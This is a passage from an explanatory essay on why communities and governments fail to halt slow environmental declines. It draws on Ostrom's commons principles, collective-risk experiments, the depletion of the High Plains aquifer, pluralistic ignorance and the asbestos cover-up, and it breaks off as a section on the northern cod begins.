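Hardin thought that only private ownership or coercion by the state could save a commons, though he hoped that people would agree to the coercion. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes many groups that managed without either being imposed from outside. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best spots. They drew up a list of named fishing sites and assigned them by lot each September, and then every boat moved one site along each day. A fisher due at a good site had a strong reason to arrive early and chase off anyone who had taken it, so the rule needed hardly any policing.

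Ostrom compared institutions that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to share eight conditions:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people subject to the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
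5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government recognises their right to organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies fit within larger ones.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás checked these conditions against 91 later studies and found them well supported. But the conditions describe commons that already work. A group whose members trust each other may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to limit its catch, so monitoring may contribute less than it appears to. Ostrom also described failures, such as the Turkish ports of Bodrum and Izmir, where fishers with different gear and competing interests never managed to limit their numbers. Hardin eventually accepted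 that his argument applied to an *unmanaged* commons. The ten households are few and meet at weddings, so they would have better prospects than he allowed.

### Rulers who do not feel the harm

Ostrom's third condition fails if someone outside the group makes the rules. Suppose a steward decides how many extra nets the households may set, collects a fee of 1 for each, and lives on fish from another lake. With ten extra nets, the steward gains 10 and the households lose 100 in total. The steward therefore wants all ten, and may fully understand what they do to the fish. This is **elite insulation**. If the steward ate from the same lake and lost 2 on every net, as each household does, the loss from even the first net would exceed the fee.

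In principle, the households could buy the steward off for 11, a little over 1 each. But every household would prefer the others to pay, and the steward could take the money and license the nets next year anyway. The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) argues that the second obstacle is a general one. Because people with power cannot credibly promise not to use it later, bargains that would benefit both sides often don't happen.

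Diamond claims that such conflicts are less likely to ruin a society when its rulers cannot escape the consequences. His example is the Netherlands, where rich and poor both live on land below sea level and would drown together if the dikes failed. He links this to the high share of Dutch citizens who belong to environmental organisations. This is a single example, and other features of a rich democracy could explain the membership figures. He contrasts the Dutch with the Maya kings and the Norse chiefs of medieval Greenland, whose position, he writes in *Collapse*, in the end only meant that they starved after everyone else.

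Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, put a similar idea into equations. They started from a standard model of predators and prey, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. To this they added a store of wealth and divided the people into commoners, who do all the extracting, and elites, who do none:

$$\dot{x}_C = (\beta_C - \alpha_C)\,x_C \qquad \dot{x}_E = (\beta_E - \alpha_E)\,x_E$$

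$$\dot{y} = \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta x_C y \qquad \dot{w} = \delta x_C y - C_C - C_E$$

The dots stand for change over time. The numbers of commoners ($x_C$) and elites ($x_E$) rise with births (β) and fall with deaths (α). Nature ($y$) regrows at a speed set by γ, up to a maximum λ, and shrinks as commoners extract from it at the rate δ. The extracted resources become wealth ($w$), which both classes consume ($C_C$ and $C_E$). Each elite person receives κ times a commoner's share, and κ is 10 or 100 in the unequal societies.

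When wealth drops below a certain threshold, everyone's consumption shrinks in proportion. Commoners were living at subsistence, so they begin to die at once. Elites begin to die only when wealth has fallen to 1/κ of the threshold. With the paper's typical values, people in a famine use up a tenth of the remaining wealth each year. In a simplified case where production stops and the numbers of people stay the same, elites would begin to die about 23 years after commoners if κ is 10, and about 46 years after if κ is 100.

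The equations cannot show that this is why rulers let a collapse happen, because they don't model decisions. Motesharrei and colleagues set the extraction rate δ by hand at the start of each run, and it stays fixed even if the ruling class feels the famine on the first day. Even in a society without elites, extraction at 5.5 times the best rate permanently destroys nature, wealth and population. Inequality adds a second route to collapse, in which the elites' consumption starves the workers on whom everyone depends.

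In comments that the journalist Keith Kloor published in *Discover* in 2014, Tainter objected that there was no evidence that elite consumption had caused any ancient society to collapse. Motesharrei and colleagues describe their model as a framework for thought experiments, not an account of particular cases, and acknowledge that holding κ fixed is a limitation. Shillor and Ali Kadhim (2023), in *Analysis and Simulations of the HANDY Model with Social Mobility*, have since extended the model to let people move between the classes and to separate renewable from non-renewable resources. HANDY is useful for showing how long wealth can postpone harm, but evidence that rulers fail to act because they are insulated has to come from cases such as the Aral Sea.

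### Costs now and benefits later

A decline can also continue because the reward for stopping it comes too late. Suppose the steward does live off the lake, and can adopt a rule that costs 5 now and saves 20 in ten years. At 5 per cent interest, the saving is worth 20/1.05¹⁰ today, or about 12. The rule is a good investment at any interest rate below about 15 per cent. But a steward who will leave office in four years, and cares only about results before then, would reject it because the saving comes after they leave.

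The prospect of re-election may not be enough to make the rule worthwhile for the steward. If elections come every four years, the steward must win two of them to be in office when the saving arrives. With even odds each time, the saving is worth only about 3 to the steward, still less than the cost. The steward would need about a 64 per cent chance of winning each election for the expected saving to cover the cost. A fisheries minister deciding on next year's cod quota faces much the same calculation.

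Voters could solve the problem by rewarding foresight, but they may not do so. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but made no measurable gain where it had spent more on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

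The results fit explanations other than the voter myopia named in the title. One is that people notice a relief cheque more easily than a flood that did not happen. Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), showed with a formal model that even rational voters may decline to reward prevention, because they cannot easily tell necessary spending from spending that serves a politician's own ends. On that account, part of this short-term incentive comes from a problem of perception, but a politician choosing between relief and prevention faces the same incentive whatever its cause.

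Experiments can measure how willing people are to pay for a later benefit when no politician is involved. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues did this in *Intra- and Intergenerational Discounting in the Climate Game* (2013). They gave €40 to each player in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, it secured a further €45 for every player. If the total fell short, there was a 90 per cent chance of losing the €45.

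When the €45 was payable in cash the next day, seven of ten groups reached the target. When it was payable seven weeks later, four of eleven did. In the third version, the researchers would spend the money on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit future generations, and none of eleven groups succeeded.

The three versions test somewhat different things. With cash at stake, the game is close to a coordination problem in the strict sense. If the other five have paid €20 each, the sixth pays €20 to protect an expected €40.50, so even a selfish player should do it. The drop at seven weeks suggests that a fairly short delay can disrupt this kind of cooperation, though with so few groups the size of the effect is uncertain. With the trees, a selfish player has no reason to pay. Players may also have doubted that anybody would value €45 worth of oaks at €45. The third result is therefore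 better evidence of how far people will give up money for future strangers than of how patient they are.

Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues found more generosity in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014). They divided people recruited online into successive "generations" of five. Each generation received a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the five took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, all later generations got nothing, at no loss to the players who had exhausted the pool.

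About two-thirds of the players held back, taking 10 or less. The pools still almost always ran out within a few generations, because one greedy player was enough to deplete them. If four people take 10 and one takes 20, the group takes 60. If each player independently has a two-in-three chance of holding back, all five will do so only about one time in eight.

The researchers then let each generation vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. The groups now sustained the pool consistently. If each player has the same two-in-three chance of showing restraint, a majority of the five will do so about four times in five. Hauser and colleagues found that voting also changed what people proposed, because players who had feared that their restraint would be pointless now knew that the vote would bind the others too. But when the vote bound only three of the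 five players, the other two could take what they liked, and the benefit disappeared.

Hauser's players, whose votes saved the pool, faced an easier choice than the American voters who did so little for disaster preparedness. The players voted directly on the policy, knew exactly what it would achieve, and did not have to judge a politician's motives. They also knew the point of collapse, which people in real declines often do not. The vote worked because most players were already willing to leave something for the next generation. If most had been greedy, the median proposal would have emptied the pool.

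### The High Plains aquifer

The High Plains aquifer, much of which is called the Ogallala, lies under about 175,000 square miles of eight American states, from South Dakota to Texas. Nearly all the water pumped from it irrigates crops. In the dry western parts, rain replaces that water slowly, and levels began to fall soon after large-scale pumping started around 1950.

The decline of the High Plains aquifer is unusually well measured. By 1951, surveyors had recorded drops in the water level of more than 50 feet in parts of Texas. In the late 1970s, Kume, Dunlap and colleagues reported that levels in part of Wichita County, Kansas, were falling by one or two feet a year, and attributed this to irrigation. Congress later ordered the US Geological Survey (USGS) to monitor the whole aquifer. Kansas now measures about 1,400 wells every winter, and *High Plains Aquifer Index Well Program* (Butler,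 Whittemore and colleagues, 2025) describes 33 more whose levels anyone can watch online in real time. Butler (2023) also presented a map of the losses to a committee of the Kansas House.

USGS's *Water-Level and Recoverable Water in Storage Changes, High Plains Aquifer* reports that the average level across the whole aquifer fell by 16.5 feet between about 1950 and 2019, and that about 10 per cent of the recoverable water was gone. The level changed by less than 5 feet in more than half the area, but it fell by an average of 44 feet in Texas. Buchanan (2026), in *Assessing the water woes of western Kansas*, reports that the water in an irrigation well near Goodland, in north-western Kansas, was 95 feet below the ground in 1966 and 157 feet below it in January 2026. The well is typical of many in that region.

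The latest Kansas figures, which are provisional, come from Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase*, released in April 2026:

| Part of the Kansas aquifer | Change in 2025 (feet) | Average yearly change, 1996–2025 (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region | +0.2 | −0.57 |
| West-central district | +0.18 | −0.53 |
| North-west district | −0.21 | −0.49 |
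| South-west district | −0.62 | −1.66 |

The overall rise ended five years of decline, but much of it was due to heavy rain, which also reduced the need to pump. Western levels had dropped by almost a foot the year before, according to the Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels fall across western, south-central Kansas*. Levels elsewhere are still falling. HPWD's *2026 Water Level Measurements are Complete* (2026) reports an average fall of 0.57 feet in the High Plains Water District in Texas. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln reports a fall of 0.29 feet in Nebraska in the year to spring 2025.

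So a failure to perceive the falling water is not a plausible explanation. The commons dilemma is the obvious alternative, because water that one farmer saves may end up in a neighbour's well. *Groundwater Pumping and Spatial Externalities in Agriculture* (2012), by Lisa Pfeiffer and C.-Y. Cynthia Lin, found that farmers in western Kansas do pump more when neighbours can draw on the same water, but estimated that this effect accounts for only about 2.5 per cent of all pumping. Water moves sideways through the ground slowly, so a farmer who leaves some in place keeps much of it.

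If that estimate is roughly right, most of the depletion would have happened even if each farm had drawn from its own sealed tank. Micha Gisser and David Sánchez's *Competition Versus Optimal Control in Groundwater Pumping* (1980) had reached a compatible result for a New Mexico basin, where it found that the best possible management would have earned farmers little more than unrestricted pumping did. The calculation counted farm income but not, for example, effects on the streams that groundwater feeds. On this view the decline was largely chosen, though not by the people who will want to irrigate in fifty years. Kansas officials have used similar words. *2023 Status of the High Plains Aquifer in Kansas* (Whittemore, Butler and Wilson, 2023) records that in December 2022 the Kansas Water Authority, a state advisory body, declared that the "policy of planned depletion" no longer served the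 state's interest.

One group of irrigators did limit its pumping. In 2012 Kansas passed a law that let local groundwater districts propose their own pumping limits, which the state's chief engineer would then enforce. Farmers in Sheridan-6, an area of about 98 square miles in the north-west, were the first to use it. *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms. From 2013 each irrigator could pump 55 inches of water per eligible acre over five years, about a fifth less than before. Meters recorded the pumping, and penalties could reach $1,000 a day. In 2018 the irrigators could have moved to a looser limit of 66 inches, but they voted to keep 55. The limits now run to the end of 2027, according to the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Sheridan 6 LEMA* page.

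Whittemore and colleagues found that average pumping in 2013–2022 was 36 per cent lower than in 2002–2012, and irrigation about 24 or 25 per cent lower after allowing for rainfall. The yearly fall in the water level slowed from 1.4 feet to 0.6. Lambert and colleagues compared wells inside Sheridan-6 with wells up to three miles outside it. Pumping inside fell by 24 per cent relative to the outside wells in the first five years, but by only 12 per cent in the next five. The gap may have narrowed partly because the neighbours adopted a weaker limit and Sheridan-6 irrigators could now carry over unused water.

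The arrangement meets several of Ostrom's conditions: it has a boundary, a limit that users proposed, meters, penalties, and a state that recognises and enforces the deal. These features seem to matter more than good intentions or better equipment. Whittemore and colleagues note that earlier efforts to make irrigation more efficient failed because farmers often used the water they saved to irrigate more land or grow crops that need more water. Having a local agreement is not enough by itself. The wider north-western district adopted limits in 2018 but set them above what the average irrigator already used, and by 2022 its total irrigation had not measurably changed.

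Sheridan-6 also suggests that incentives alone may not explain why farmers kept pumping. Melgares (2023) reports that Bill Golden, an agricultural economist who studied the area before the limits began, had predicted that the farmers would lose money. Lambert and colleagues point out that total pumping stayed well under the cap, and infer that irrigators soon learned to use less water without hurting their profits. If so, the farmers had judged the water level correctly but kept pumping partly because they overestimated how much money they would lose by cutting back. However, the study could not measure profits. Its evidence is that the farmers saved on pumping costs and twice chose to renew the limits. Some farmers may also have reached their individual limits even though total pumping stayed below the cap.

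Whittemore and colleagues estimate that Sheridan-6 would still have to cut its pumping by another 18.7 per cent to hold its water level steady for the next few decades. Wichita County has cut more. Its irrigation was about 40 per cent lower in 2018–2022 than in 2005–2017, for similar rainfall, and Western Kansas Groundwater Management District No. 1 (2026), which runs the county's limits, says pumping there is close to the rate that would keep the water level stable. But the county acted about forty years after Kume and colleagues reported the decline in its groundwater. By then, parts of the aquifer were so thin that farmers struggled to pump enough for their crops. South-western Kansas has far more water left, with an aquifer averaging 142 feet thick against 32 in Wichita County's district. Its irrigators apply the most water per acre, and in 2023 they had no local limits like Sheridan-6's.

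## How each failure can cause the other

The farmers of Sheridan-6 could see the water level falling, but they seem to have overestimated what it would cost them to pump less, which made their incentive problem worse. Failures of perception and coordination often combine in this way. Ignorance of a decline can remove people's reason to cooperate, and people who profit from the decline, or who cannot stop it alone, may have reasons to stay ignorant of it or to keep others ignorant.

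### Nobody knows where the limit is

Suppose that an extra net on the lake now earns a household 10 at once, and that the lake's future is worth 50 to each household. The biologist has established that the stock will survive five extra nets but collapse after the sixth. Once five are in the water, nobody sets another, because it would earn its owner 10 and cost 50. The households need no warden, only somebody to count the nets. (If they all had to decide at the same moment, each might set a net for fear that six others would. That is a coordination problem in the strict sense, and a meeting could solve it.)

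Suppose instead that the biologist can say only that each net adds 10 percentage points to the risk of collapse. A net still earns 10, but its owner expects to lose only a tenth of 50, or 5. All ten households therefore set a net and the fish stock collapses, even though they value the fish as much as before and all know that too many nets will destroy the stock. Under **threshold uncertainty**, people know that a collapse point exists but not where it lies. Here, that uncertainty turns a problem that would have solved itself into a commons dilemma.

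Partial knowledge can be enough to deter people from setting too many nets. If the biologist could narrow the collapse point to four equally likely numbers of nets, say five to eight, the fifth net would add 25 percentage points of risk. Its owner would expect to lose 12.5, so nobody would set it. With six possible numbers, the expected loss would be about 8, and everyone would go ahead.

The economist Scott Barrett developed this reasoning for climate treaties in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries know where a catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is well worth the cost, then, as he puts it, nature itself enforces their agreement.

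Manfred Milinski and colleagues had already built a game for studying such agreements in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). The rules were much like those of Jacquet's later experiment with the oak trees. Six students had €40 each and a shared target of €120. But if they fell short, they risked losing whatever they had kept. When the risk was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one did, and at 10 per cent none did.

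Self-interest explains much of this pattern. A student who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. One who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle risk and €36 at the lowest. But half the groups failed even at the highest risk, where paying made sense. The students all knew the target, but they could not talk to each other.

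*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which players could communicate. In groups of ten, 400 students could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but both were non-binding.

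When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, average purchases fell from 151 chips to 77. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, some of them with an uncertain loss as well, 16 were sure to fail and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of failing. Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, but about four in five then bought less than they had pledged, compared with only 2 per cent of players who knew it.

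The value of the chips can also be used to predict where cooperation should break down. Each expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by 1/R, which is worth €15/R. The chip is therefore worth buying only if R is less than about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by comparing five ranges, all centred on 150 chips.

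| Where the threshold could lie | What the lower risk from one more chip is worth (net cost €0.95) | Groups, out of ten, certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 |

In the 145–155 version, the six other groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between ranges of 10 and 20 chips. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows.

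These were students playing once for small sums, and people who depend on a resource may be more careful. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020), Rocha, Schill and colleagues ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers and found that those who faced thresholds kept cooperating, on average. But in the wider literature, according to the short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, people generally contribute too little or extract too much when they do not know the threshold. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) cites exceptions in which an uncertain threshold raised contributions. It seems fairly safe to say that uncertainty usually weakens cooperation, but the near-total collapse in the chip game may be particular to its design.

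The households could pay for a better survey, but paying for it is another commons dilemma. Without it, each household gains 10 from its net and loses 50 when the lake collapses. If a published survey located the threshold, each would be at least 40 better off. If the survey costs 60, no household would buy it alone. Contributions of 6 each would cover the fee, but every household would rather the others paid. The households may therefore fail to fund the survey, never learn where the threshold is, and lose the lake.

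Information is worth even less when only one household receives it. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. If everyone else's behaviour stays the same, the information is never worth more to one person than the cost of contributing, because someone who doesn't know the threshold can always contribute to be safe. In the model, cheap information helped more groups succeed, but expensive information reduced the number that did. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk.

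### Everyone sees the decline, but not that others see it

Each household at the silting marsh needs to know what its neighbours are likely to do, as well as that the marsh is silting up. It should help to clear the silt only if there is at least a 42 per cent chance that all nine others will come. Suppose the biologist writes privately to every household about the silt. All ten now know about it, but none can be sure that the others have read their letters. Even a household that assumes they have may not know whether they expect anyone else to come.

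If the biologist instead reads the letter aloud at the landing place, every household hears it, sees the others hear it, and knows that they have all noticed one another listening. The silting is now **common knowledge**, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. The households learn no more about the marsh than the letters would have told them. But each has more reason to expect the others to come, and the work depends on that expectation.

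People can also be wrong about what others think. In **pluralistic ignorance**, most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 8,000 American adults. In the survey, 79 per cent thought people should try to fight global warming, but respondents guessed, on average, that 61 per cent did.

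The American study by Andre and colleagues led to a global survey, for which Gallup interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of people in their country would, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. For each extra percentage point in a person's guess, the chance that they were willing to give was about half a point higher. Oxford's Smith School reports that delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly underestimated global support about as badly as the public did.

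If false pessimism holds people back, correcting it should lead them to do more. The American study gave some support for this. Its participants divided $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming. Those who first learned how many Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 (about 5 per cent) more than others, and those who learned how many think people should try gave $16 (about 6 per cent) more.

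Later tests have been less encouraging. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, told people in 11 countries how many others in their country believed in human-caused climate change. This made them slightly more willing to express their own opinion but had little other effect. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, showed Germans a page of real poll results. Two weeks later, those who had seen it still gave higher estimates of public support, but the effects on their own attitudes and intentions were small and soon faded.

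Kevin Tiede and colleagues then compared what people say with what they do. In one of their surveys, 37 per cent of participants said they would donate to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 per cent did so when they had the chance. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, reports that participants were nearly right about how many would say they would donate, guessing 34 per cent, but greatly overestimated how many would actually do so, guessing 23 per cent. In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede attributes this to people pulling their estimates of any proportion towards the middle, so that they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. Telling participants the true figures had no clear effect on how much they gave.

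This weakens the case that pluralistic ignorance is a major cause of inaction on the climate. Some of the gap between 69 and 43 per cent may come from how people estimate percentages in general. The 69 per cent figure is also based on what people told an interviewer, so a household that doubts its neighbours will help may be right.

However, none of these experiments created common knowledge, because participants learned the figures individually, with no sign that everyone else had learned them too. A donation also does some good even if few others give, whereas a day's work on the marsh is wasted if one household stays at home. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about problems in which people need confidence in one another before they will act.

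Correcting people's beliefs about what others think has worked better where people mainly feared disapproval. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Learning the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service by more than a third, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs. The men had little to lose by signing up except, as they had thought, their neighbours' good opinion. Learning the true figure can remove that fear, but it doesn't reduce any other sacrifice an action requires.

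### Incentives that produce blindness

People may also fail to see a decline because seeing it would be painful and would not help them. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled how such denial spreads. A simplified version set on the lake runs as follows.

1. The biologist tells all ten households that the stock is failing.
2. Each household either faces the news or puts it out of mind. One that puts it out of mind comes to believe that the lake is healthy. (Bénabou also considers people who half suspect themselves of doing this.)
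3. Each household decides whether to fit out its boat for another full season, at a cost of c. One that believes the news stops fishing, and one in denial carries on.
4. Until the result is known, each household lives with hope or dread. The number s measures how much those feelings matter to it compared with the result itself.
5. If the lake is healthy and everyone fishes, each household gains H. If it is failing and everyone fishes, each loses L. A share α of that loss comes from the household's own fishing and the rest from the others'.

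If a fraction D of the other households are in denial, the gain from joining them is

$$G = sH - (c + \alpha L) + s(1-\alpha)LD$$

The first term is the pleasure of looking forward to a good season. The second is the harm from the mistake, which includes the cost of fitting out and the damage the household does to its own prospects. The last is the dread the household would feel if it faced the news and had to live with knowing what its neighbours are doing to the lake. The formula omits the damage the neighbours actually do because it happens whether or not the household faces the news.

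Suppose H = L = 10, c = 1, and α = s = 1/2. Adding up each household's feelings, costs and final result gives this table.

| Other households in denial | Result for a household that faces the news | Result for one in denial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| Four | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| All nine | −7.5 | −6 |

If the other nine households face the news, the tenth does better by facing it too. Once four of the others are in denial, it does slightly better by joining them. If all ten are in denial, each ends up with −6 when they could all have had 0, but none would gain by being the first to face the news.

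One household's denial makes denial more attractive to another only if it harms that other household. This condition for contagion holds in any commons where people in denial go on taking too much. If the neighbours' misplaced optimism did some good instead, for example by keeping them paying into a common fund, it would make denial less attractive to others, and denial would limit its own spread. Bénabou also found that in hierarchies, both realism and delusion tend to spread downwards from the leaders.

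The model offers one explanation of why the people living directly beneath Diamond's dam reported no fear. They faced a great danger that they could do nothing about, and such dread makes denial attractive. The model also implies that a remedy for a failure to coordinate, such as an enforced limit on fishing, might help to cure a failure to perceive. A household that no longer had to dread its neighbours' conduct would have one less reason to look away. Repeating the biologist's count would not help, because every household has already heard it.

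The evidence that incentives bias individual beliefs is stronger than the evidence that denial spreads in the way Bénabou describes. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed Americans the same scientific statement about future warming alongside different remedies. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, and 55 per cent did when it was free-market innovation. Dislike of the remedy had apparently affected their view of the problem. The experiment did not test whether one person's disbelief made disbelief more attractive to others.

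### Interested parties who hide the harm

Companies that profit from a slow harm can also keep other people from seeing it. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders and manufacturers valued because it does not burn, is among the best-documented cases. Inhaled fibres can cause scarring of the lungs (asbestosis), lung cancer, and cancer of the lining around the lungs (mesothelioma). Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so even honest observers would have needed a long time to recognise the link.

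Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930 a government study found asbestosis in about two-thirds of long-serving workers, and Britain introduced rules on factory dust the next year. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published evidence of a high risk of lung cancer at an asbestos factory in Rochdale, against the owner's wishes. Researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma in 1960, including in people who had only lived near the mines. By the mid-1960s specialists broadly accepted that asbestos caused cancer. In 1999, 101 years after Deane's report, Britain banned the last type still in use, and the European Union adopted a ban the same year. The United States did not ban chrysotile, the only type it still imported, until 2024.

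Some of the delay was deliberate. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The lawyer agreed. Asbestos companies also paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they could approve anything it published. Mice in the experiments developed tumours, but the companies had all mention of cancer removed before the results appeared in 1951. Such efforts to hide a harm or make good evidence look doubtful are often called *manufactured doubt*.

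Concealment cannot explain the whole century, though. Deane's report was public, and the British government had its own figures on asbestosis by 1930. British consumption kept growing until the 1970s, even after the evidence on cancer was widely available. The companies profited immediately, while the workers fell ill decades later, often after they had retired. Manufactured doubt probably mattered most between the 1930s and the 1960s, when it delayed recognition of the cancers. The slow progress towards a ban after that looks more like elite insulation. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

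*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 report by the European Environment Agency, covered 14 cases, and a second volume in 2013 added 20 more. Together they include asbestos, overfishing, leaded petrol and tobacco. The contributors repeatedly found that somebody had given a credible warning years or decades before governments acted. They blamed gaps in research and monitoring, but also short-term economic interests and regulators who were too close to the industries they supervised. Many of the cases thus combine a failure to perceive with a failure to coordinate.

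A government that acted on every early warning would sometimes act on a false one. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They judged that only four were actually false alarms, including the 1976 US campaign to vaccinate against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Many of the others involved real risks or remained unresolved, and some had not led to any regulation.

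The choice of cases limits what these volumes can show. Most of the hazards were included because they had turned out to be real, so the warnings about them look prescient. The 88 alleged false alarms are not a fair sample of warnings either, since a mistaken warning that everyone ignored would seldom have attracted a critic. In the earlier example of sixty stable lakes, about ten biologists would have written mistaken letters to the ministry, and a historian who studied only collapsed lakes would never come across them. The volumes are good evidence that officials often neglect sound warnings, but they cannot establish how often a warning at that stage is sound.

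Manufactured doubt can also undermine cooperation by making a threshold seem less certain than it is. In the model by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people passed information about the threshold through a network. False information reduced the number of successful groups, especially when it started with the best-connected people, but honest errors in passing information on did not. People who had paid to learn the truth kept the damage local, and the population recovered once the sources of false information were gone. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention that misinformation written by language models may be harder to detect than misinformation written by people. No experiment has yet combined this sort of manufactured doubt with a real resource. In fisheries, even the historical claims are disputed, including the claim that Canadian officials suppressed research on the northern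 cod.

### Is the distinction still useful?

If each failure can cause the other, naming them separately may seem pointless. A historian could describe almost any decline as an inseparable mix of ignorance and bad incentives, much as Bazerman does with predictable surprises.

One reply is that the two failures should respond differently to publicity. Suppose a source everyone trusts publishes the facts and they become common knowledge. This should end a pure failure to perceive, because the people with the power to act lacked only the information, but a pure commons dilemma should continue because each owner would still profit from an extra net.

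In some cases, the response to publicity helps distinguish the two failures. Governments agreed to cut CFCs 28 months after the paper on the ozone hole, although talks had already begun. In western Kansas, surveyors had published falling water levels for decades while most farmers continued to pump. Mixed cases are harder to classify because publicity can fail for reasons other than incentives. In Bénabou's model, households don't believe the news even though it is public from the start. A company that profits from doubt will try to make people distrust the source.

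The information may also be too vague, as an experiment with a variant of Milinski's game suggests. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, told groups of six that the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The wider range made no clear difference. Groups given the narrower range contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 in groups given no new information. Their estimated chance of avoiding the loss was 61 per cent, compared with 42 per cent, though with ten groups in each version this difference could be luck. Groups with the narrower range could have guaranteed their safety by paying $22 each, but only two of the ten paid that much. An observer who saw only the groups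 with the wider range might have concluded that information was useless and that the players' incentives were the whole problem.

Publicity can also succeed without teaching the people in charge anything. American law requires water suppliers to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants in the drinking water. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the larger ones, which had to mail the reports directly, cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent as a result. Those suppliers were already testing their water, so they probably improved because they now had to answer to customers who could see the results. The reports told customers about a problem they had failed to perceive and gave suppliers an incentive they had lacked to fix it. The publicity test therefore works best when applied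 to each group separately, to distinguish those who learned something new from those who only found that others were now watching.

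## The collapse of the northern cod, year by year

The northern cod off Newfoundland is a standard example of a decline that people allowed to continue. For most of the decade before 1989, the government's own scientists were too optimistic about the stock, and the people who doubted them had little influence. In the usual account, scientists warned that the fish were running out and politicians ignored them, which would make the collapse a simple failure to coordinate. Records from the time support that account for only about two years, 1989 and 1990.

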